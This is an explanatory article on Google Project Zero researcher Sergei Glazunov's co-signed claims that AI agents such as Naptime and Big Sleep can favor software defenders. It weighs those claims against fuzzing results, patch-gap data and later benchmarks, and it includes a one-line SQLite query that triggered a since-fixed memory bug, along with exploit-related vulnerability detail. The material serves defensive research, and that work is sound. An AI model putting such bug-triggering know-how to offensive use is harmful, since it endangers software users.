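# Sergei Glazunov's stated views on what AI offers the defenders of software

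## Who is speaking, and in which documents

Sergei Glazunov is a security researcher at Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. In 2024 he was named on two posts on the team's blog about finding such flaws with large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The first post introduced an experimental system called Naptime. In the second, a team of sixteen that included Glazunov announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable bug in the database engine SQLite. The team hoped that such work would one day give defenders an "asymmetric advantage", one attackers cannot match, but cautioned that an older kind of tool would probably have done at least as well at the time. Almost everything on the public record about Glazunov's view of AI comes from these two posts, both of which he published with others.

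### A browser specialist

Google Project Zero, founded in 2014, studies zero-days, which its members define as vulnerabilities that attackers know about and for which the vendor has no patch. Many people in the field use the term more loosely, for any flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. The team's slogan is "make 0-day hard". Its members break into software, report what they find and push vendors to make changes that would make the next break-in harder.

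Google Project Zero (2019) presented its founding principles at the Black Hat security conference. They include that good defense requires detailed knowledge of offense, and that openness benefits defenders more than attackers. So the team already believed that something both sides can use may still favor the defenders, years before anyone there applied this idea to AI.

Glazunov's staff profile at Google Research, *Sergei Glazunov*, gives browser security as his current focus and does not mention AI. In a typical piece of his solo writing, a post from January 2021, Glazunov (2021) analyzed the exploits that real attackers had used against Chrome in a "watering hole" attack, where the attacker booby-traps a website that the victims are likely to visit. The exploits all used flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript programs in web pages.

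Glazunov is probably the "Sergey Glazunov" who won $60,000 in a 2012 Google contest for an attack on Chrome. Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) recounts that the attack chained together about 14 bugs and quirks. It started from universal cross-site scripting, a kind of browser flaw that lets one website run code inside another, and the research paper on Glazunov's Google profile is about the same kind of flaw. But the contest took place two years before Project Zero existed, and the blog post identifies the winner only as a frequent finder of Chrome bugs.

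### The terms, mostly through bugs he found

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. Chrome lets a website turn on certain experimental features by putting a token in the page. For one such feature, the code that turned it on assumed that none of the page's own JavaScript had run yet, but a page could run some JavaScript first and add the token afterwards. Glazunov reported this flaw, as GitHub's *Attack of the clones* (2024) notes.

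An **exploit** is an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Writing one can take far more work than finding the vulnerability, as it did with a mistake Glazunov disclosed in Chrome. The developers had rewritten two functions that create arrays and left out a check on the maximum length. Although the omission looked harmless, *Simple Bugs With Complex Exploits* (Faraz, 2020) explains that an attacker could exploit it, but only by a very roundabout route.

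Many of the worst vulnerabilities are **memory-safety bugs**, which let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. In *JS Engine Security in 2025*, Glazunov's colleague Groß (2025) gives the example of a function that returns the number at a given position in a list of 100 numbers. The function refuses any position of 100 or more, but the programmer forgot about negative ones, so a request for position -1 returns whatever is in memory just before the list. A program that writes to such a position can overwrite data that other code relies on. Big Sleep found this sort of mistake in SQLite.

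**Fuzzing** means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, uses a toy program that asks for two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. Suppose the fuzzer picks each number from a range of a thousand. Blind guessing would need about a million tries on average. Most modern fuzzers do better because they record which parts of the program each input reaches. After a thousand tries or so, the fuzzer guesses 42 and a new part of the program runs. The fuzzer keeps that input and makes small changes to it, and finds 43 after perhaps a few thousand more tries.

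Coverage-guided fuzzing works only when inputs that get closer to the bug also reach new code. It also helps if most inputs are valid, so engineers build target-specific fuzzers that use knowledge of one program's input format and features. Fuzzilli, which Google uses on V8, generates JavaScript programs because random bytes would almost never form one.

**Variant analysis** starts from a bug that the developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones still in the code. The Big Sleep team describes the assumption behind it as "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". That was true of a memory-safety bug, an out-of-bounds read in V8, that Glazunov reported in August 2023. Other researchers later found a similar one and used it at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working exploits, as they explained in a 2024 Black Hat talk.

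According to *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), Big Sleep found a bug in one of V8's compilers, and a different AI system, AFuzz, then found the same underlying mistake in another V8 compiler.

An **agent** is a language model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to their results. The log at the end of the Naptime post, by Glazunov and Brand (2024), contains a small example. The target is a short test program that reads four bytes as a number, reads the next four as the length of the text that follows, and copies that text into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits.

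Under the original rules of the test, the model GPT-4 had to reply with a single string, without first working through the problem. It answered with four B's and a row of A's. This input cannot succeed because the program reads "AAAA" as a length of more than a billion, does not find that many characters of text, and rejects the input.

In Naptime, the same model could look up the source code function by function, compute exact bytes with a Python script, run the program in a debugger, and try again when an attempt failed. Its reported successes counted only if a separate component confirmed that the program had crashed.

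### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Glazunov and his colleague Mark Brand signed the Naptime post, *Project Naptime: Evaluating Offensive Security Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates it to 20 June 2024. Work on the system had started in mid-2023, mainly to automate variant analysis. The name is a joke about the researchers napping while the software did their jobs.

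For all that, the post is largely an argument about measurement. Earlier in 2024, researchers at Meta had released a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models did poorly at finding and exploiting memory-safety bugs, and were not likely to disrupt attack or defense in their present state. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard, because they gave a model one shot and no room to reason. They proposed five principles instead:

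- let the model reason at length
- let it interact with the program
- give it specialist tools
- set tasks whose solutions a machine can verify with certainty
- run many independent attempts, because a model turned out to be bad at weighing several hypotheses within one attempt

Scores rose sharply under those conditions. The authors worried that a badly designed test could make people miss a real jump in what models can do.

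The Big Sleep post followed on 1 November 2024, according to SANS NewsBites' *Google 'Big Sleep' LLM Tool Finds Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2024). This time the purpose was to announce a result, and the work had moved from small test programs to live software. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed.

Glazunov and Brand had already mentioned colleagues at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. By November, Google Project Zero was calling Big Sleep a collaboration between the two groups and said "This isn't just a Project Zero effort any more". Big Sleep is an agent that uses a language model, so SANS was not quite right to describe it as a language model. In the successful SQLite run, the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro.

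It is hard to tell from outside how much of Naptime's design survived in Big Sleep. *Agentic Fuzzing*, whose authors built AFuzz, says that Google has not disclosed Big Sleep's architecture. The Naptime post is therefore the fullest public description of how the system works, or at least of how it worked in mid-2024. By late 2026 Google was using Big Sleep regularly on V8, according to Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI*.

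### Whose opinion is it?

The statements that matter most come from four different speakers, if one goes by how the posts introduce them:

- Glazunov and Brand, as "we": given the right tools, current models can do vulnerability research, though "admittedly rather basic", and in future they may find bugs that fuzzing cannot reach.
- "The Project Zero team", in the same post: these tools need substantial progress before they make a real difference to the daily work of security researchers.
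- The Big Sleep team, as "we": the work has great defensive potential and is a promising path to an asymmetric advantage.
- "The position of the Big Sleep team": at present a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

The claim about an asymmetric advantage, which makes Glazunov's views interesting outside his field, first appears in the second post, signed by him, Brand and fourteen others. The body of the earlier Naptime post, which he and Brand signed, mentions defense or defenders only in quotations from Meta's researchers.

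Glazunov's and Brand's signatures are fairly good evidence of what each of them thinks, since it would be odd for either to publish claims they did not believe about a system they had built themselves. But readers cannot tell who wrote which sentence. The opinion they credit to the Project Zero team is presumably theirs too, since both belonged to it, but a team's opinion is what its members can agree to sign, and any one of them may privately be more hopeful or more gloomy.

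The list under the Big Sleep post is much weaker evidence. It includes "everyone who has contributed to this effort", meaning the project rather than the text, so someone who improved the debugger interface could be listed without having written any of the post. The names are in nearly alphabetical order (Buesing comes before Brand), so the order doesn't indicate who led.

The list supports the conclusion that Glazunov worked on Big Sleep, and it names him under a text making these claims. He probably did not think the claims were false, or he would have had reason to object. The list does not show how strongly he believed them. The wording ("hopeful", "promising path") is vague enough that one member could have signed with a 20% chance in mind and another with 80%.

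The trade press tends to miss these distinctions. Security Boulevard's *Google's Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* attributes many sentences of the Naptime post to Glazunov and Brand. That is fair, since both signed it, but the article also describes the project as being about variants of malware, when the variants are bugs. The posts themselves are a more reliable source for Glazunov's views.

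Glazunov does not appear to have discussed AI on his own in any talk, interview or article. Project Zero's researchers do publish under a single name, as he did in his 2021 post on the Chrome exploits, so house style does not explain the gap. Other people have spoken publicly about Big Sleep. Vaibhav Tulsyan of Google DeepMind, another of the sixteen, was the speaker at *Big Sleep*, an online event about the project held by the discussion group BuzzRobot. Google's Heather Adkins talked about the company's AI bug hunter with Jack, Boileau and Gray in *AI models can hack well now and it's weirding us out*, an episode of the podcast Risky Business. Nothing that Tulsyan or Adkins said, or that Google has since published about Big Sleep, is evidence of what Glazunov thinks.

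The two posts also contain nothing on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, or on people losing control of such systems. The closest they come is a remark by Glazunov and Brand that automatic checking of the agent's output is critical "considering the autonomous nature of the system". In context, this remark is about reliability, since they want to be sure that a reported bug is real. The adversaries in both posts are human attackers, and the AI is a tool. Glazunov may well have opinions about the larger risks, but neither post includes them.

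## The argument that AI can favor defenders

In Google Project Zero's post on Big Sleep, the team wrote that if defenders find a vulnerability before the software comes out, there is "no scope for attackers to compete". Fuzzing already catches many bugs in time but misses others, and the team was "hopeful" that AI could find more of those. It called this "a promising path" to an asymmetric advantage for defenders.

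"Hopeful" hedges the claim about what AI will be able to find, and "promising path" hedges the claim that this will give defenders the advantage. The remark that attackers have no scope to compete is unhedged, and it is true of fewer bugs than one might expect.

The team did not define "asymmetric advantage", but it would have to come from two things defenders have and attackers lack: they control the code, and they can work on it before anyone uses it. Skill at finding bugs isn't enough, since attackers could be good at that too. Secrecy can't be the source either, because the team said it would keep publishing so that the public state of the art stays close to the private one.

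Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI agents can find exploitable bugs that existing tests miss.
2. Defenders can run these agents on code before they release it.
3. A bug that developers fix before release is never open to attackers.
4. Defenders search first, cover enough of the code, and can fix what they find.

The team stated the first three premises more or less outright, and the third is close to true by definition. The team didn't state the fourth in the post, but the argument depends on it. Developers who catch 90 of 100 new bugs still ship the other ten, and an attacker may need only one of them.

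### The SQLite bug

Before October 2024, there was little evidence for the first premise. With Naptime's tools and up to 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on Meta's buffer-overflow tests, where Meta's best result had been 0.05 out of 1. But Glazunov and Brand pointed out that such tests always contain a bug, while much of real security research is working out where to look.

Variant analysis avoids some of that difficulty by giving the agent a place to start. The Big Sleep team picked SQLite for its first large experiment on real software, partly because another group's AI system had recently found a less serious bug there. The researchers removed trivial commits (recorded changes to the source code) by hand, then gave the agent the developers' description and the changed lines for each remaining commit.

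The commit that led to the discovery changed how SQLite handles conditions in queries on "virtual tables", whose contents a piece of code supplies on demand. The agent's first idea was that SQLite might mishandle some of these conditions. It adapted and ran a test that came with the commit, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite didn't have. So the agent searched the source code for virtual tables it could use and chose generate_series, which produces a series of numbers.

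The bug was in the code for that table. When a query sets a condition on a column, SQLite notes the column's number. Ordinary columns count up from 0, and the special value -1 stands for the rowid, an identifier for each row. The generate_series code subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a short array. For the columns it was written to handle, this gives 0, 1 or 2. For the rowid it gives -2, so the program writes to memory just before the array starts. In the team's tests this overwrote part of a memory address that the program was about to use. One line was enough to trigger it:

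`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The team reported the bug in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. No official release ever contained it.

That is a very clear example of premises 2 and 3. It also supports premise 1, since SQLite's own tests and Google's fuzzing service for open-source software had both missed the bug, and the team failed to find it by fuzzing afterwards. However, the team judged the bug "likely exploitable" but did not describe a working exploit. SQLite's developers had also already written a check that the array position must lie between 0 and 2. The check stops the program in test builds and is absent from release builds, so the agent had to find an input that would fail an existing check. The team also did not publish how many commits the agent examined or how often it found nothing. One success shows that an agent can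 find such a bug, but it is little evidence of how much of a codebase the agent would cover.

### Cheaper triage and repair

The agent's description of what it was looking for was vague until the program crashed, then improved a lot. The agent traced the crash to the -1, wrote a query to trigger that case, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to the developers.

This led the team to claim a second benefit. If agents can supply a good root-cause analysis along with the crash, then triage (deciding which reports are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them) and repair could take much less work. Easier triage and repair are a better candidate for an asymmetric advantage than bug-finding, because attackers don't have to sort through thousands of duplicate reports or write a patch that leaves everything else working. The root-cause analysis itself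 is less one-sided, because someone writing an exploit would want it too.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) provides some evidence for this from Chrome. Triaging a bug report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. An automated system now removes spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug, works out when it entered the code and how severe it is, and passes it to the right developer. The Chrome team estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month, though it says the savings are hard to measure. For most vulnerabilities, AI agents also draft several possible fixes, criticize them and write tests before a developer reviews the result.

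Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. This is the best available evidence that defenders can fix the bugs they find, although few software projects have Google's resources. Some of the effort that AI saved also went into handling more bug reports, since by March 2026 the Chrome team had already received more that year than in all of 2025.

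### Bugs caught before release

Much of what Big Sleep did once for SQLite is now routine at Chrome. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google AI agent that repairs vulnerable code, run every 24 hours on all changes to the browser. Google says they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, from reaching users in May 2026. Big Sleep has reviewed new commits to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, every day since April. Google Project Zero counted 45 V8 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep reported by the end of September and developers then fixed.

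The team's claim is fully true of bugs stopped this way, because an attacker who knew about one would have had nobody to use it on.

The 20 or so bugs blocked in a month are a small share of the total, though. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* gives four weeks as the interval between major versions at the time, so 1,072 fixes in two versions comes to more than 500 every four weeks, or about 25 for every bug blocked. The comparison is rough, because the 1,072 include a backlog built up over many years, and some of those bugs may never have reached users either. Still, it suggests that most of the bugs AI is helping to remove from Chrome had already shipped.

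### Attackers can read the same commits

SQLite and most of Chrome are open source, so an attacker can point an agent at each new commit just as a defender can. The SQLite discovery is good evidence for this objection, because the people who found the bug were outsiders working from public code. A malicious group could have found it the same way, kept quiet and waited for the release.

The argument still holds, at least in part, because before a release defenders can find a bug later than an attacker does and lose nothing. Suppose a new bug sits in public code for four weeks before it ships, and an attacker finds it on day 1 and a defender on day 20. The defender can fix it before the release, when the attacker has no users to attack.

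Defenders can have this advantage without having better AI, but its size depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Suppose each side's agent independently finds a random 60% of new bugs. The attackers will find 60% of the 40% that the defenders missed, which gives them 24% of all new bugs on release day. That figure drops toward zero if both agents tend to find the same bugs, and could rise as high as 40% if the attackers have a much better model. Results do vary from run to run, which is one reason Google scans the same code several times.

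Defenders can also look for flaws earlier. Chrome now uses AI models to scan changes as developers submit them, so that flawed changes can be stopped before they join the main code. The Chrome team says it does this because bulk scans of the whole codebase can't keep pace with how fast developers change it. The scans are also meant to catch small changes that make previously safe code elsewhere vulnerable.

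This argument assumes that a defender is searching for vulnerabilities, and an attacker choosing where to point an agent would presumably prefer projects that no defender has searched yet. SQLite had such a defender in October 2024 only because some Google employees picked it for an experiment. Even Chrome relies on more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form, and the Chrome team can't scan every change to that software before the change becomes public. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps open-source maintainers respond to vulnerability reports.

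### Bugs that shipped long ago

In early 2026 the Chrome team used Google's Gemini model to search the wider browser code and found a bug more than 13 years old. Chrome runs the code that displays web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over that code. The bug was a sandbox escape: an attacker who had taken over the sandboxed code could have tricked the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* gives the bug a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

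The find strongly supports premise 1, since 13 years of testing had missed the bug. But attackers had the same 13 years to find it. There's no sign that anyone exploited it, though that is only slightly reassuring, because Chromium's developers admit they can't guarantee that a given bug was never exploited before it was fixed.

Attackers apparently found another old bug before defenders did. The bug, cataloged as CVE-2025-6965, is a flaw in SQLite, and CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected. In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced that Big Sleep had discovered the flaw, that it had been "known only to threat actors", and that Google had stopped them before they could use it. This is Google's account of its own success, made well after the post that lists Glazunov.

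Google later told the news site The Record that its threat analysts had seen traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown vulnerability but couldn't tell what it was. The analysts passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the vulnerability (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). Google would not say who the attackers were or what the traces looked like, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the story. CIRCL's entry also describes a smaller role for the AI than Walker did, crediting a human researcher, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

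The flaw resembles the one from 2024. According to Google's technical description, reproduced in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), it occurs when a certain kind of query refers to more than 32,767 different columns. SQLite then stores a position in a number format too small to hold it. The position comes out negative, and the program reads and writes outside an array. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw within about two days of the report.

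Walker called the flaw critical, but Google's own advisory rated its severity high. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it one step below critical because an attacker would first need a way to get complicated queries to the database.

If Google's account is right, defenders succeeded, but not in the way the Big Sleep team had described. Attackers had competed and were ahead. Defenders caught up because they had seen the attackers' preparations and had a tool that could turn a vague clue into a specific bug. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, argues in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, under time pressure. Joyce adds that AI favors defenders because they own and control the systems. That argument works well for Chrome but less well for SQLite, which Google doesn't own. Google needed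 SQLite's developers to act quickly, and after they did, everyone who had built SQLite into their own software still had to update it.

### The patch gap

Fixing a bug doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches their machine. The patch gap is the time between when a fix appears in public source code and when it reaches users' machines. During that time an attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong, and attack people who don't have it yet. Security researchers call these N-day attacks. They take less work than attacks that require finding a new bug, because the fix shows the attacker where to look. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers have begun to use AI to automate the comparison of old and new code.

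A change to Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach most users. This delay gives defenders time to find and remove a new bug before it ships, but it helps attackers when the change contains a security fix. To limit this, Google copies fixes for severe enough security bugs straight into the current version.

Finding more bugs makes the problem bigger, since every fix is also a public hint. SecurityWeek reported more than 1,800 Chrome bugs fixed in 2026 by late July. One October update fixed 247 more (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*), and another 204 fixes followed in November (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). A fix can also lead attackers to similar bugs that nobody has fixed. The Big Sleep team started its project partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already patched.

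So the claim that attackers cannot compete fails here too. But defenders do control how long the gap lasts. Chrome moved to a two-week update cycle in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks*), and Google has been testing two security releases a week.

Faster releases have a limited effect, because Chrome usually installs an update when the user restarts the browser. The Chrome team says that triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, and that the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. The team is also working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, so that most updates would not need a restart.

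## The caution that specialized tools may do as well

The Big Sleep team was more modest about what it had built than about the work's potential. In its post, Google Project Zero called the results "highly experimental" and reported the team's view that, at the time, a target-specific fuzzer would probably be "at least as effective (at finding vulnerabilities)".

Elsewhere in the post, the team describes running a fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours without finding the SQLite bug. This seems to clash with the caution, but the fuzzer was a general one.

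### What the team compared

The words in parentheses limit the claim to finding bugs. They leave out building the fuzzer, which can take an expert weeks, and diagnosing and repairing each bug it finds, which the team hoped agents would make easier. So the team could believe that a good fuzzer would find as many bugs as an agent and still think the agent would be more useful overall.

The team also didn't say what it was holding equal. A fuzzer that takes three weeks of expert time to build but costs almost nothing to run might win a comparison at equal computing cost but lose one at equal total cost.

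### Why fuzzing missed the SQLite bug

Fuzzing needs a harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, used a SQLite harness built without the generate_series extension, which contained the bug. That omission is understandable because, according to the bug report, which credits Glazunov and which Vulners reproduces, SQLite turns the extension on by default only in its command-line shell. The library that other programs embed doesn't include it by default, which also limited the harm the bug could do.

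A second harness contained an older version of the faulty function, from before the bug. Neither harness could have found the bug, however long it ran. A third setup covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

The Big Sleep team tried that third setup with AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer that works on almost any program. The researchers checked that the starting inputs contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid", but AFL still found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. They then made the task easier, for example by adding the words to AFL's dictionary of text to insert. Even then, AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggers it.

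AFL is poorly suited to SQL because it alters inputs without knowing the language's grammar. Most of the results are not valid SQL, so SQLite rejects them before they reach any interesting code. The team also found that code coverage was a poor guide to this bug. That is probably because a query with a condition on an ordinary column runs much the same code as one with a condition on the rowid. AFL would then have no signal that an input was closer to triggering the bug.

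A fuzzer built for SQLite could get around both problems. Suppose it generates only valid queries, and for each one picks one of 50 tables and one of 20 kinds of condition. About one query in 1,000 would combine generate_series with a condition on the rowid, and a computer can run 1,000 queries very quickly. But this works only if whoever built the fuzzer included generate_series among the tables and rowid conditions among the kinds of condition, which is easy to do once you know about the bug.

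So AFL's failure does not refute the team's claim. The test was also fairly small. A standard experiment on FuzzBench, a service for comparing fuzzers, runs each fuzzer 20 times on each program, for 23 hours each time, as *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2023) explains. That comes to 460 hours, about three times what the team spent. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, also stresses how much results depend on randomness, the target and the environment.

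Specialized fuzzers had a good record on SQLite. Its developers credit dbsqlfuzz, which alters the query and the database file together, with finding obscure faults that earlier fuzzers had missed. In *Assertion violation, Segmentation Fault, and Heap Buffer Overflow* (2023), Maik, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, reported what looked like four separate faults found by fuzzers that use an SQL grammar. Two were serious memory-safety bugs.

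This record makes the caution plausible, but it leaves open why the agent found the vulnerability first when SQLite already had a specialized fuzzer. The Big Sleep post doesn't mention that fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, so it's unclear whether it ever ran on the affected code. The team's claim was about what a suitable fuzzer would find if someone built one and aimed it at the right place, which is easier to defend than a claim about the fuzzers people were actually running.

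### The earlier caution, from Naptime

Glazunov and Brand had been similarly careful in June 2024, after testing Naptime on Meta's CyberSecEval 2. The tests are small artificial programs. In one set, the model must make the program print a score it could not normally reach by using a buffer overflow, in which data is written past the end of its allotted memory. In the other, called "advanced memory corruption", the model must make the program crash.

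For the runs with Naptime's tools, the researchers compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which turns many silent memory errors into crashes. The model had up to 20 attempts at each task, each lasting up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which helps separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts. The scores range from 0 to 1, and the two researchers also used AddressSanitizer for the memory-corruption scores with Meta's prompt.

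| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, corrected, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, corrected, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

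On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the Naptime environment. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 in twenty tries with Meta's prompt, all of it from partial solutions that needed little more than an input of the right length. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 on the first try and 1.00 within ten.

The memory-corruption result is weaker than it first looked. The top score of 0.76 was well above Meta's best of 0.24, but when Glazunov and Brand reviewed the solutions, they found that many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. The programs often passed the model's input directly to a function that decoded hexadecimal digits, and any other character, such as a "Z", made that function stop the program. With that check removed, the two best models scored 0.58 and 0.55. On a single try, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it, and it did better with Naptime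 only over repeated attempts.

Even a perfect score on the tests would not have shown that a model could do security research. The tests always contain a bug and show how the model's input reaches the program, whereas a researcher studying a large system has to work out what an attacker can control. Glazunov and Brand thought solving such challenges was closer to "targeted, domain-specific fuzzing", which an expert uses as one step in a manual review. So the comparison with specialized fuzzers predates Big Sleep.

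The researchers' results also support their opposite worry, that a bad test could hide a breakthrough. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on the buffer-overflow tests with Naptime and 20 tries. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, it scored up to 0.72. The AFL test could similarly understate what fuzzing can do, since a poor match between fuzzer and target can make the whole technique look weak.

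### Agents and fuzzers on the same bugs

The team's claim was about late 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since then. One of the better tests was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven autonomous systems searched real open-source projects for bugs, most of them planted by the organizers. Planted bugs allow a fairer comparison than bugs in heavily fuzzed software, where the ones that fuzzers find easily are already gone.

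Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same challenges. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs: 30 of 40 in C programs and only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The test favored the fuzzers because it used only harnesses that could reach a bug. Even so, six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, which could work out complicated input formats and satisfy checks that randomly changed inputs almost never pass. Of the 22 such bugs, 15 were in challenges that showed the systems which code had changed, much as the Big Sleep team had done with SQLite.

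All seven systems also ran fuzzers, though, so the competition did not pit agents against fuzzing. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, credits a component built around language models with only 5.9% of the inputs that proved a bug. The system's developers caution that such figures miss the help components gave each other. I think that, as of mid-2025, the 2024 caution still looked reasonable for C but wrong for Java.

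The gap is much wider in a later comparison, the Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results*, which covers 304 known vulnerabilities, with three trials of up to eight hours per task. The projects' own fuzzers found 80 of them, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found 244 using the model Opus 4.6 and basic instructions. When they succeeded, both usually took around half an hour, and the agent cost about $17 a trial in model fees.

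These fuzzers had harnesses written for each project, but such harnesses usually involve much less tailoring than a tool like dbsqlfuzz. Eight hours is also a short run for a tool that many projects run continuously.

The comparison of AFuzz with Fuzzilli comes closest to a direct test of the team's claim, since Fuzzilli was built for JavaScript engines. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, the researchers ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours and found no bugs. AFuzz found 40 in about a month, including three duplicates. Four of the 40 earned bounties totaling $35,000.

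This result is not decisive, because Google has been running Fuzzilli and other fuzzers on V8 for years, on far more machines. The bugs left in V8 are mostly ones that Fuzzilli is bad at finding, so another three days of it were unlikely to find much. In those three days it reached only about 18% of the code. AFuzz was also so expensive that the researchers could run it on only about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected as starting points.

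None of these studies settles the question, because none gave an expert and an agent the same budget and a fresh target. Still, the agents' lead is now large enough that "at least as effective" is probably false as a general rule, though it may hold for some targets.

### Different bugs

Two tools can find the same number of bugs without finding the same ones. If a fuzzer and an agent each find 100 bugs, the agent could add anywhere from zero to 100 new ones, depending on how many the fuzzer also found. Someone who already runs a fuzzer mostly wants to know how many bugs an agent would add. The Big Sleep team wrote that its approach might uncover "a distinct set of vulnerabilities".

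That idea has held up better than the comparison of effectiveness. In the OpenSSF comparison, the agent found 170 bugs that the fuzzers missed, and the fuzzers found six that the agent missed. OpenSSF writes that "neither approach subsumes the other", though the agent came close to subsuming the fuzzers on these bugs.

Chrome's developers see more of a role for fuzzing. In July 2026 Google said it was still "especially effective" at finding bugs that come from interactions between distant parts of the code or from combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. This makes sense, because a fuzzer will try millions of combinations, including ones an agent would usually have no reason to try.

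Agents do better when finding a bug requires understanding what the code is for. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one that fuzzers had missed for years. An HTML table cell can use the setting `rowspan=0`, which means "extend to the last row". If a page then adds more than 65,535 rows, the count no longer fits in the space Firefox reserved for it. The test that triggers the bug is tiny, but a fuzzer would have to combine that setting with a table that long. Mozilla's engineers also found AI much more thorough than fuzzing at looking for sandbox escapes.

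Fuzzing was still finding bugs in Firefox too. Of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026, 271 came from one campaign with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while roughly 37 came from fuzzing and other techniques that did not use the AI pipeline. Those 37 were a small share of the April total, but more than the 20 to 30 security bugs that Firefox typically fixed each month in 2025 from all sources. The AI was also working through a backlog, whereas fuzzers had already had years to search the code, so its April figure may not last.

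### Agents that use and build fuzzers

Some bugs can be triggered only by using AI agents and a fuzzer together. Team Atlanta, which won the DARPA contest, tested this on 54 vulnerabilities in Java programs in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*. The fuzzer Jazzer triggered eight of them, and again triggered eight when given about 17 times as many processor cores and twice as long. A system that combined Jazzer with agents triggered 41, including seven that neither the agents nor the fuzzer could trigger alone. In one case, an agent built an archive file that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's random changes completed it.

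Agents can also write harnesses, which would have helped with the SQLite bug. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a text-conversion library whose existing harness always supplied a large enough output buffer. The agents suspected a function variant that lets the caller choose the buffer size, so they generated a harness that supplied very small buffers. They confirmed a memory-safety bug within 12 minutes.

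In a more ambitious case, which the security firm Trail of Bits reported in July 2026, its engineers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. Because the code had already been well reviewed, the model built a set of fuzzers instead of reading it again. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), that work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The most successful harness found bugs that appear only when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data, a condition the library's standard harness did not create.

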